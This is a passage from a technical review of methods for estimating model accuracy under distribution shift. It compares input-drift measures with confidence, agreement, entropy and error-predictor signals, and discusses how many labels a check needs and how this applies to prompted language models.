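Lin and colleagues tested a large model, GPT-4.1, using MATH, a collection of competition problems, as the source and two altered versions of it as the targets. The simple version changes surface details of the problems, such as the numbers, and the hard version changes the logic needed to solve them. They expected that GPT-4.1 had seen MATH during training but not the altered problems. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic on both versions, and the gap was larger on the hard one.

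Most of the language models and word lists tested as representations of the problems gave a ν² close to 1 for the hard version, meaning the altered problems looked almost the same as the originals. A drift measure based on those representations would have given little warning. GPT-4.1's own representation showed a much larger difference and left the least room for omitted variables.

The sensible allowance varies a lot between tasks. In two further experiments, Lin and colleagues trained models to do well in the worst case that the bound permits. The benefit peaked when they set ρ × C_Y × C_D to about 0.06 for hate speech on two social networks, and to about 0.8 for rating how positive a sentence sounds. In the second task, writers had positive intentions in the source texts and negative ones in the target texts, and a text only partly reveals its writer's intention.

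Accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the inputs. In one example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the new domain's labels are corrupted at random. If this happened to 10% of the shop's labels, a classifier that was 91% accurate would now match 0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 9% = 82.8% of them, regardless of what the reviews said. A labelled sample would help where a second drift measure would not, and in this case it is only needed to estimate a single rate.

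The shop can also use labels from past shifts to set the assumed strength of the omitted variables. It can raise that strength until the bound reaches the accuracy it measured on those labels, then use that value as a starting point for the next shift of the same kind.

### Domains that are harder or easier in themselves

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the accuracy drop the source drop, because its reference point is accuracy in the source. They argue that we also need the target drop, which is the accuracy that the same kind of model would reach if trained on the new domain, minus the accuracy of the model we have. The two are related:

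source drop = target drop + (attainable accuracy in the source − attainable accuracy in the target)

The source drop of 0.2 points on Koh and colleagues' clothing reviews is the sum of a target drop of 7.8 points and a difference in difficulty of −7.6 points.

Accuracy rises under drift when the new domain is easier by enough to outweigh the accuracy lost to drift, as happened with gift cards in the same experiment. A model can even beat one trained on the target domain, as in Calderon and colleagues' hypothetical example of a model trained on graduate mathematics and tested on elementary problems. If a model were instead trained on elementary problems and tested on graduate ones, its accuracy would fall far below its level on elementary problems (a large source drop), but it might still do better than a model trained on graduate problems, because it could at least solve the warm-up questions.

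Their experiments cover seven language tasks, with at least five domains in each, and more than 14,000 shifts in total. They measured drift as the JS divergence between word frequencies. These are the average results for fine-tuned models:

| Task | Correlation of drift with source drop | Correlation of drift with target drop | Variance in source drop explained by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 | 34% |
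| Sentence pairs | 0.02 | 0.16 | 83% |
| Sentiment about particular aspects | 0.53 | 0.54 | 27% |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 | 75% |
| Question generation | 0.02 | 0.19 | 96% |
| Summarization | 0.07 | 0.15 | 95% |
| Title generation | 0.09 | 0.38 | 92% |

In every task, drift correlated more strongly with the target drop than with the source drop, which is the one the shop needs to predict. In five of the seven tasks, its correlation with the source drop was close to zero.

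JS divergence is the same from electronics to books as from books to electronics, but the difference in difficulty changes sign when the source and target are swapped. Over all pairs in both directions, the covariance between divergence and this difference is therefore exactly zero, so difficulty acts as noise in the relation between drift and the source drop. Fitting a separate line for each model removes the effect of the source's difficulty, but the target's difficulty still varies from point to point.

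The no-drop baseline has a similar weakness. In six of the seven tasks, performance in the new domain correlated clearly more strongly with the performance attainable there than with performance in the source domain. For sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.82 with attainable performance and −0.28 with source performance.

Label proportions can also change the difficulty. Calderon and colleagues normally kept 20% of questions unanswerable in every question-answering domain. When they let that share vary between 5% and 40%, RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7.

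The shop can look for this problem in its past shifts by training a classifier on each labelled department, measuring the attainable accuracy there, and checking whether the regression's largest errors were on unusually easy or hard departments. This check doesn't show how hard the new domain is. Calderon and colleagues conclude that estimators may perform poorly without knowledge of the target domain, such as a labelled sample.

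### Past shifts of the wrong kind

A regression may pass every test on past shifts and still fail on a new kind of shift. Garg and colleagues showed this with image classifiers whose categories each contain several kinds of animal. They fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the fall in the model's confidence, using shifts such as blurred or noisy pictures of the kinds of animal in the training data. They then applied it to kinds of animal that were absent from the training data. The relation between confidence and accuracy had changed with the kind of shift, so the regression only reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, which is still too large for most purposes.

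Leaving out one department at a time, as Elsahar and Gallé did with their domains, wouldn't have revealed this. A harder test leaves out a whole kind of shift. For example, the shop could fit the line to differences between departments, then test it on differences between years or on reviews from another website.

### How many labels does a check need?

A random sample of labelled book reviews can reveal all of these failures, because it measures accuracy directly. The number of labels depends on how small an error the shop wants to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. If the measured accuracy on n examples is p:

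standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error of a difference between two separately measured accuracies is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

Suppose the classifier was 91% accurate on 5,000 electronics reviews, and its true accuracy on books is 88%. With about 480 labelled book reviews, the confidence interval for the drop extends 3 points either side, so a measured drop must be at least 3 points to be distinguishable from zero. The measured drop will be smaller than that about half of the time, so this sample has only an even chance of detecting the drop. For an 80% chance, the true drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires about 1,070 labelled book reviews.

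| True drop from 91% | Labels for an even chance of detection | Labels for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 | 120 |
| 5 points | 190 | 400 |
| 3 points | 480 | 1,070 |
| 2 points | 1,120 | 2,830 |
| 1 point | 9,330 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the electronics accuracy is already too uncertain, so the shop would also need more labelled electronics reviews. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, similarly notes that with a few thousand test items, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise.

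The average drop in accuracy between product categories in Chang and colleagues' experiments was about 1 point, so a small labelled sample can't confirm that a drift-based estimate is accurate to within a point. It can still reveal a large error. For example, if the regression predicts 83% and the classifier gets 93 of 100 labelled reviews right, the 95% interval for the classifier's accuracy is 88% to 98%, so the prediction is almost certainly too low.

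These counts hold only if the examples are independent. Ten reviews of the same novel may share the same difficult vocabulary, so they carry less information than reviews of ten different books. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage. If grouping doubled the standard error on the book reviews, the shop would need four times as many labels for the same precision. Sampling one review per book would avoid most of the problem.

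The sample also has to be drawn at random from all current reviews, not just flagged or disputed ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows that combining labelled and unlabelled data needs a correction when their input distributions differ, and that the user must first decide which population the estimate is for.

The same labels can help the shop decide whether to retrain. It can estimate the target drop by running the old classifier and a newly trained one on the same held-out book reviews. Both classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult reviews, so the difference between their scores is less noisy than if each were tested on a separate sample. By Miller's formula, if the two have equal standard errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, using the same reviews halves the variance of the difference.

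A correct estimate of overall accuracy can hide a large loss in a subgroup. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The 2-point drop may not matter clinically, but if it all came from a tenth of the patients, accuracy for them would have fallen by 20 points. Their method uses labels from both domains to test whether any subgroup has lost too much accuracy, and whether a change in the inputs or in P(y|x) caused the loss. The user sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting, because people start to ignore alarms after repeated ones about negligible shifts.

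Such a loss is easier to detect than the overall drop if the shop has chosen the group in advance. About 1,000 random labels would include 100 from a group that makes up a tenth of the reviews, which is plenty to detect a 20-point fall. Detecting the 2-point overall drop would take nearly 3,000 labels. Searching through many groups is harder because some will look worse by chance.

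## Do the model's own outputs predict accuracy better than input drift?

Drift measures use only the text of the new reviews. The shop also has the label its classifier gave each review and, usually, the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to that label. If confidence is typically 97% on electronics reviews and 70% on book reviews, accuracy is probably lower on the book reviews, and the shop can see this without measuring drift.

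The classifier's outputs are no better than drift measures at revealing concept drift, because a frozen classifier calculates them from the text alone. They may have an advantage over drift measures because they depend mainly on the parts of the text that affect the classifier. For example, a new page template could raise PAD to 1 but hardly change the classifier's probabilities.

The signals require different kinds of access:

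| Signal | What the user needs, besides the new texts |
|---|---|
| Model-agnostic drift measure | Training texts and a labelled in-domain set |
| Confidence | The model's probabilities and a labelled in-domain set |
| Agreement between models | Labels from at least three models for the same task, and a labelled in-domain set |
| Entropy of generated text | Probabilities of the likeliest words at each step, and some labelled benchmarks |
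| Learned error predictor | The model's labels, and a record of which earlier ones were right |

### Counting the confident predictions

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a simple way to turn confidence into an accuracy estimate. Garg and colleagues introduced it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled in-domain examples.
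2. Choose a threshold so that the share of those examples with confidence above it equals that accuracy.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled examples above the same threshold. This share is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the shop has ten labelled electronics reviews and ten unlabelled book reviews, with these confidences:

- electronics: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.75, 0.66, 0.58
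- books: 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55

If the classifier is right on eight of the electronics reviews, the threshold must leave eight of them above it, so 0.72 works. Seven of the ten book reviews are above 0.72, so the estimated accuracy on books is 70%.

The threshold doesn't have to separate right labels from wrong ones. For any threshold:

accuracy − share above = share right but below − share wrong but above

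Step 2 makes the two shares on the right equal in the labelled data. ATC gives the correct accuracy on new data if they stay equal there. If the classifier starts making confident mistakes, the share that is wrong but above the threshold grows, and the estimate is too high.

Garg and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a classifier relies on one genuine cue and one coincidental cue. ATC estimates accuracy correctly no matter how often the coincidental cue matches the right label in the new data. But it can overestimate accuracy if the strongest values of the genuine cue are missing from the new data.

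They also tested ATC on two text tasks with DistilBERT. The errors below are in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the source data.

| Method | Star ratings on Amazon, MAE | Toxic comments, MAE |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Reweighting by confidence | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement between two models | 17.9 | 16.7 |

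ATC was the best method on both. But the comparison leaves out the no-drop baseline, so it is hard to tell how useful an error of 1.6 points is. In Chang and colleagues' experiments on Amazon categories, assuming no drop gave an error of about 1.5 points, although their task had two labels instead of five star ratings.

ATC predicted the accuracy of image classifiers less well when the new pictures showed kinds of object or animal that were missing from the training data. On four such tests, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 when the kinds were familiar. The other methods had even larger errors. On one of the tests, ATC's error was 10.2 points, compared with 13.3 for the regression that Garg and colleagues had fitted to familiar kinds of animal.

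A single threshold can also hide differences between labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each label. In one test on small photographs, separate thresholds cut ATC's error in estimating sensitivity and precision from 17.1 to 8.5 points. Sensitivity is the share of examples with a given label that the model labels correctly, and precision is the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. A shop that mostly wants to catch complaints might therefore set separate thresholds for positive and negative reviews.

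### Measuring the fall in confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, which is 79.6% for the ten book reviews. But the classifier was already overconfident by 4.1 points on electronics, where its average confidence was 84.1% and its accuracy was 80%.

The difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for this by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the in-domain accuracy:

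estimated accuracy = in-domain accuracy − (in-domain confidence − new confidence)

For the book reviews, this gives 80 − (84.1 − 79.6) = 75.5%. The correction works if the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both kinds of review. If overconfidence grows with drift, the estimate is still too high. ATC gave 70% for the same reviews, so two methods that use the same confidences can differ by several points.

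Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) compared DoC directly with drift measures in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted regressions to artificially corrupted versions of the pictures, then predicted accuracy on naturally different ones, such as sketches and video frames. Assuming no drop in accuracy gave an average error of 23 points, and PAD was hardly better. The error was 10 points with MMD, 9.2 with average confidence and 5.0 with a regression on DoC. DoC without a regression had an error of 7.2 points, so it beat MMD without labelled shifts to learn from.

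DoC's advantage disappeared when the regressions were applied to other artificial corruptions, where DoC and the Fréchet distance both had an error of 3.9 points. The drift measures seem to have contained useful information, but their relation to accuracy changed more between artificial and natural shifts than DoC's did. Like PAD*, the distances used each classifier's last hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't test measures that work without access to the model.

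DoC did badly on photographs that researchers had selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Its error was 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence.

### Comparing several models

Instead of using one model's confidence, we can check how often several models give the same label. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between neural networks often changes under drift in the same way as their accuracy. Their method works like this:

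1. For each pair of models, calculate how often the two agree on the in-domain data and how often they agree on the new data.
2. Convert these shares with the probit function, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and fit a straight line that predicts agreement on the new data from in-domain agreement.
3. Convert a model's in-domain accuracy in the same way, put it into the line, and convert the result back into an accuracy.

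Suppose the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.1. The probit of 91% is 1.34, so the line gives 0.8 × 1.34 − 0.1 = 0.97, which converts back to an accuracy of about 83%.

The method also includes a check on whether its estimate can be trusted. When accuracy on the new data had a strong linear relation to in-domain accuracy, agreement on the new data had a strong linear relation to in-domain agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When one relation was weak, so was the other. A user can therefore plot agreement, which needs no new labels, and distrust the estimate if the points are scattered. The check can't detect a new labelling rule, because agreement would not change.

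The refined version of the method also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data. Its errors were 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight image shifts with strong linear relations. On two shifts with weak relations, its errors were 5.5 and 5.0 points, while ATC's were about 12. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests.

The method needs at least three models. Baek and colleagues also tried copies of one model saved during training, which gave errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets. The shop could do the same if it trained its own classifier. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the approach to language models fine-tuned for question answering, and finds closely matching lines even for models with different pretraining.

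The fitted line matters a great deal. The disagreement method in the DistilBERT table works without a fitted line. It treats the share of texts on which two models disagree as the error rate, and it was off by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so they agree much more often than they are right.

### Entropy in generated text

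A model that writes out its answer doesn't have one confidence score for the whole answer. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Entropy measures how evenly these probabilities are spread:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If both have 0.5, it is 0.69.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, used this to estimate accuracy on whole benchmarks:

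1. At each step of an answer, calculate the entropy of the 20 likeliest tokens. Commercial services return at most about this many.
2. Summarize the answer's entropies with a few statistics. The main version uses ten, including the mean, the maximum and several percentiles.
3. On labelled benchmarks, train a classifier to predict from these statistics whether an answer is right. The main version uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees.
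4. Apply the classifier to answers on a new benchmark and average its predicted probabilities.

This method repeats the regression on single examples but uses entropy instead of drift. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested it on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten science and mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to mark the answers, and its marks matched human judgment on 99% of the 1,000 answers they checked.

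In one test, the labelled benchmarks were GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). The average error on the other eight benchmarks ranged from 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 points for GPT-OSS-20B. When the two labelled benchmarks were of medium difficulty, the errors were 9 to 19 points.

More labelled benchmarks generally helped. This table gives the median error for each number of benchmarks, over all the combinations and most of the settings that they tried:

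| Labelled benchmarks | Median MAE across the nine models (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 27 |
| 2 | 9 to 21 |
| 3 | 7 to 18 |
| 4 | 6 to 16 |

The choice of benchmarks mattered as much as the number. GSM8K and OlympiadBench together had a median error of 8.7 points, almost the same as the best set of four (8.6). The worst set of four, all hard benchmarks, had a median error of 19.1. A classifier trained only on hard problems has few right answers to learn from, so it can learn little about their entropy.

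Errors of this size would hide the small drops common in sentiment classification. They matter less here because the benchmarks differ widely in difficulty. On average, the nine models correctly answered 26% of OlympiadBench questions and 11% of LiveMathBench questions. The estimates are good enough to find a model's weak subjects, since their correlation with true accuracy was between 0.83 and 0.99 in the two main tests. However, highly correlated estimates can still have a large bias. For Gemma-3-4B, one set of estimates had a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 14 points.

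Estimates for whole benchmarks could be accurate even when entropy was nearly useless for ranking single answers. Differences in how well entropy ranked answers explained only 0.5% and 9.7% of the variation in the estimates' error in the two main tests. Chang and colleagues found a similar difference between whole-benchmark and single-answer results with drift measures.

A simple threshold often did as well as the random forest. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro applied ATC to each answer's maximum entropy, the median error over all training sets was 8 points, compared with 13 for the forest. The two tied at 9 points when the labelled benchmarks were GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and the forest was better for Phi-3.5-mini (3 points versus 6). However, maximum entropy was the best of the 17 statistics they tried with ATC, and a user would have to choose a statistic before knowing the results. The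 worst one had a median error of 20 points.

They also tested the method on WildBench, a set of real user requests in 11 categories, where another language model scored the responses. The estimates followed the scores closely for four of the nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, but the confidence intervals for the other five included zero. Response length does not explain the four good results, since length alone predicted the scores less well for each of those models. For some of them, the statistics that worked best on mathematics, such as the sum of the entropies, worked poorly here. An engineer would therefore have to check the method again for each model and type of task. Changes to the prompt format or the randomness of the output can also alter entropy without affecting quality, so they require retraining the estimator.

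Entropy Sentinel needs only one ordinary run of the model, so using it on every request adds little computation. But its experiments don't include an input-drift measure, so they can't show whether it predicts accuracy better than input drift does.

### Training a second model to find the errors

If a classifier returns only a label, a second model can learn to predict whether the label is right. Rammouz and colleagues tested such error predictors on four classifiers, including RoBERTa and GPT-4o-mini, using offensive tweets from 15 cities and reviews from 15 Amazon categories. Some error predictors were small models trained on the classifier's record in one city or category, and others were large language models given examples of right and wrong labels in a prompt.

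The estimated accuracy in each domain is the share of labels that the error predictor judges to be right. Rammouz and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of domains with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages over all training domains:

| Method | Cities | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
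| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| RoBERTa | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.314 | −0.139 |
| Linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| "Zero-shot" baseline | 0.253 | 0.157 |
| "Semantic drift" baseline | 0.042 | 0.302 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the only predictor that did fairly well on both the cities and the products. Gemma ranked the cities best but was no better than chance on the products, where true accuracies were close together. With 15 domains, a single rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.27 when there is no real relation. The averages are less noisy, but they all use the same few domains, so small differences in the table mean little.

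Rammouz and colleagues conclude that error predictors rank domains more consistently than drift measures do. According to their formula, their "semantic drift" baseline is the highest similarity between the embedding of the predicted label and the embeddings of the candidate labels. If the classifier predicts "positive" and "positive" is one of the candidates, the highest similarity is 1, whatever the review contains. Because the baseline doesn't measure drift from the training inputs, it doesn't support their conclusion.

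Every domain would then get the same score, so no correlation could be calculated. The published correlations vary, so either some predictions were not valid labels or the program calculated something other than the formula. Either way, the results provide little evidence about JS divergence, PAD or the measures that Chang and colleagues proposed. Even so, the baseline ranked the product categories better than four of the six error predictors did.

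Good rankings also didn't require good predictions for single texts. Llama and Gemma ranked the cities best, but their predictions of whether a classifier had labeled a tweet correctly were right only 64.4% and 68.7% of the time. Always predicting "correct" would have been right about 81% of the time, because that was the classifiers' average accuracy on the tweets. The study doesn't measure how close the two models' accuracy estimates were to the true values, so the estimates could still be far too high or too low.

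Correcting those estimates with old data can introduce another error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that a correction fails if it assumes that a given verdict is right equally often before and after accuracy changes. Suppose an error predictor flags 80% of the classifier's mistakes and 10% of its correct labels. If the classifier is 90% accurate on electronics reviews, the predictor flags 17% of its labels. Of the flagged labels, 47% are mistakes, compared with 2.4% of the unflagged labels.

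If accuracy on books is 70%, the predictor flags 31% of the labels. Applying the old error rates of 47% for flagged labels and 2.4% for unflagged ones gives an overall error rate of 0.31 × 47% + 0.69 × 2.4% = 16%, so estimated accuracy is 84%. It is safer to assume that the predictor still flags 80% of mistakes and 10% of correct labels. The estimated error rate is then (31 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 30%, which is correct. But those two rates could also change under drift.

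### Which signal wins on the same data?

Several studies have tested both kinds of signal on the same data. The table shows a strong drift-based method and a strong output-based method from each, with average errors in percentage points.

| Test | Drift-based method | Error | Output-based method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsahar and Gallé, sentiment | PAD* | 2.2 | Fall in calibrated confidence | 2.7 |
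| The same, with domain tags added | PAD | 4.4 | Fall in calibrated confidence | 2.8 |
| Guillory and colleagues, natural image shifts | MMD | 10 | DoC | 5.0 |
| Guillory and colleagues, artificial image shifts | Fréchet distance | 3.9 | DoC | 3.9 |
| Peng and colleagues, sentence pairs | Fréchet distance | 17.0 | Energy of the outputs | 5.8 |
| Pham and colleagues, text-to-SQL | MetaEvaluator | 3.7 | ATC | 17.7 |

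Outputs predicted accuracy better than input drift in three of the six tests, and their advantage was largest when the inputs changed in ways that mattered little to the task or that the regression had not been fitted to. The strongest result for drift is MetaEvaluator's in 2026, but the comparison was uneven because MetaEvaluator learned from many reference models and a large set of labelled synthetic data, while ATC used only a threshold. MetaEvaluator also measures embeddings that can reflect the model's answers as well as the questions.

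None of these tests includes vocabulary, structural and semantic drift, and most of the drift measures in the table use the model's own representation. So it is unclear whether ATC would predict accuracy on text better than Chang and colleagues' measures. If the shop can get its classifier's probabilities, they are probably the better starting point for estimating accuracy, but most of the evidence comes from tests on images.

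The main danger of predicting accuracy from a model's outputs is that the model can be confident when it is wrong. Suppose the classifier learned from electronics reviews that "light" is praise. It may label a book review that complains of a "light" plot as positive, with 97% confidence. Its confidence doesn't fall, but semantic drift might rise because "light" means something different in the book review.

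*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 316 tasks, such as predicting one fact about a person from others. On many tasks, the predicted probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low, even when they ranked people well. How widely the probabilities varied helped predict which tasks a model would do well on, and did so more reliably than asking the model to rate its own ability.

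Repeated answers may be a better source of confidence estimates than token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between several answers from the same model. When the language of the problems changed, this method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. It takes more compute because the model has to answer each question more than once.

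Drift measures have practical advantages even where they predict accuracy less well. The shop can calculate a model-agnostic measure before it runs the classifier, and use the same value for several classifiers. The measure can also indicate what to fix. High vocabulary drift suggests that the training data lacks certain words, and the shop can list them, which it can't do from a fall in confidence alone.

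*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) compares input drift and low model confidence as ways to choose which network traffic to label for retraining, not as predictors of accuracy. Both led to about equally good models, but selecting by low confidence required slightly more labels. Measuring drift also showed which features of the traffic had changed.

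### Using inputs and outputs together

Combining drift with confidence has had mixed results, though it should help because the two can fail on different texts. Elsahar and Gallé's regression on all their measures did no better than PAD* alone. Mandoline had more success with slices based on both the text and the model's uncertainty, though its best result on the hardest dataset also relied on a few labels from that dataset.

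*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) combines them in another way, to correct a language model's confidence. A small classifier (a probe) makes predictions for unlabelled prompts from the new domain, and the method uses these predictions to adjust how confidence converts into a probability of being right. This avoids importance weights, which are hard to estimate when prompts have many features. The correction still depends on how well the probe predicts in the new domain.

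A few new labels can make the outputs much more useful. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of several classifiers with 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Their method learns which combinations of scores go with each label, estimates the probability of each label for the unlabelled examples, and measures every classifier against those estimates. Across tasks that included toxic comments, sentence pairs and news, its error was 5.1 times lower than when using the labelled examples alone, and 2.4 times lower than that of the next best method.

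The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. The shop's old electronics labels would not meet this condition for book reviews, so it would have to label some book reviews to use the method.

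## Does the method work for large models used through prompts?

Suppose the shop replaces its classifier with a large language model prompted to label each review positive or negative. The shop can still measure accuracy on its labelled electronics reviews, but it can't measure drift from the model's training data, because developers rarely publish that data. Such models are trained on trillions of words, mostly from the web, which probably include both electronics and book reviews, so the model may do equally well on both.

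A large model used through prompts both answers questions and writes code, so it has no single in-domain accuracy. When it writes free text, there may be no single correct answer, and a person or another model has to judge the reply.

The prompt is also part of the input. If an engineer rewords the instruction, every input changes even though the reviews don't, and accuracy may change too. A drift measure that covers only the reviews won't detect this. Measuring drift over the whole prompt can make the rewording look like a change in the reviews. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for monitoring language models that choose between options, averages the model's embeddings over only the text that describes the situation, so its drift value stays the same when the options change. An instruction placed before that text would still affect the value, because each token's embedding depends on all the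 text before it.

### What should new prompts be compared with?

Without the training data, the shop has to choose another reference set, and drift means something different for each choice:

| Reference set | Who has it | What high drift suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The developer, or anyone if the corpus is open | The model has seen little text like this |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever fine-tuned the model | The model has had little practice with such requests |
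| Labelled evaluation set | The user | The measured accuracy may not apply |
| Past traffic | The user | People have started to use the system differently |

Inputs can show little drift from one reference dataset and a lot from another. For example, book reviews may be common in the pretraining text but absent from the shop's evaluation set. Traffic may also stay the same for a year without ever having resembled the evaluation set. Drift from past traffic would then be near zero, even though the accuracy figure from the evaluation set was wrong for that traffic from the start.

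The labelled evaluation set is probably the best reference for estimating accuracy, because it is the only one with known outcomes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a domain classifier trained on embeddings to compute importance weights for labelled prompts, and uses those weights to set how cautious the model's answers should be. As a safeguard, it adds an imaginary prompt with an infinitely bad score and, by default, gives it the same weight as the most heavily weighted real prompt. The shop could use the same weights to estimate accuracy if its labelled and new prompts overlap enough.

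*SHIFT-JEV* instead measures how far each new input is from its nearest neighbours in a pool of reference inputs. This avoids a weakness of the mean cosine distance, which can be large even for an input that closely matches one group of reference inputs.

Past traffic is the easiest reference to collect, but it is the least informative about accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a monitor for a service with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, the monitor uses structured descriptions of the prompts. These descriptions contain some information about user satisfaction, but the paper leaves studying their correlation with the running system's quality to future work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds this gap across the field, where existing monitors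 are better at detecting visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

### Do models answer familiar prompts more accurately?

A model's own probabilities can stand in for a training corpus that nobody outside the developer can search. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)]

If the model gives four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the perplexity is 6.3, as if the model had chosen each token from about six equally likely ones. Raising e to the power of a text's vocabulary drift is the same calculation, with word frequencies in place of the model's probabilities.

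*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this substitute on OLMo, a language model with a public training corpus. A statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occur in the corpus. But the shop also needs to know whether perplexity correlates with accuracy, and the evidence that it does is mostly about the wording of instructions.

*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) proposed that prompts with lower perplexity work better on average. It compared different instructions for the same task, averaging each one's perplexity over 1,000 inputs. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) found strong negative correlations between perplexity and accuracy on most of its tasks, but not on sorting news stories into four topics. These results can help an engineer choose an instruction. They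 don't show that a model makes more mistakes on inputs with higher perplexity, because they compare instructions rather than individual inputs.

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question occurred in 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, the corpus used to train a family of small open models. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had to answer from memory, the counts predicted correct answers with a ROC AUC of about 0.6, roughly as well as the combined drift measures of Chang and colleagues ranked reviews. The counts had no measurable relation to correctness when the question came with a passage containing the answer.

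The probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor on all three question sets. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues then combined the signals in small decision trees and tested them on sets where half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether an answer was right.

| Questions | Threshold on answer probability | Tree using answer probability | Tree with prompt probability and corpus counts added |
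|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (from memory) | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open (from memory) | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA (from a passage) | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks. Results there varied by 6 to 13 points between repeated runs. The counts also included sequences from the answers, which helped the tree detect replies that consisted only of "Q:", a formatting failure that has little to do with unfamiliar questions.

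Exact overlap also quickly becomes rare as sequences get longer. The corpus lacks 44% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions. Single words have the opposite problem, because a large corpus contains nearly all of them. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens from different web corpora. Two of these corpora each contained 99.99% of the words in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but with different frequencies. Based on those frequencies, the questions had a cross-entropy of 11.2 bits under one corpus and 11.5 under the other, and the corresponding models scored 73.7% and 70.2%. As expected, accuracy was higher where cross-entropy was lower, but the corpora differ in many other ways.

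How often the answers appear in the pretraining data predicts accuracy much better than the questions alone do. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the documents in a small model's pretraining corpus that contain the answer to each question. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. However, this count requires the correct answer, so researchers cannot calculate it for unlabelled questions. A question made of common words can have a rare answer, which may be why the questions alone predict so little.

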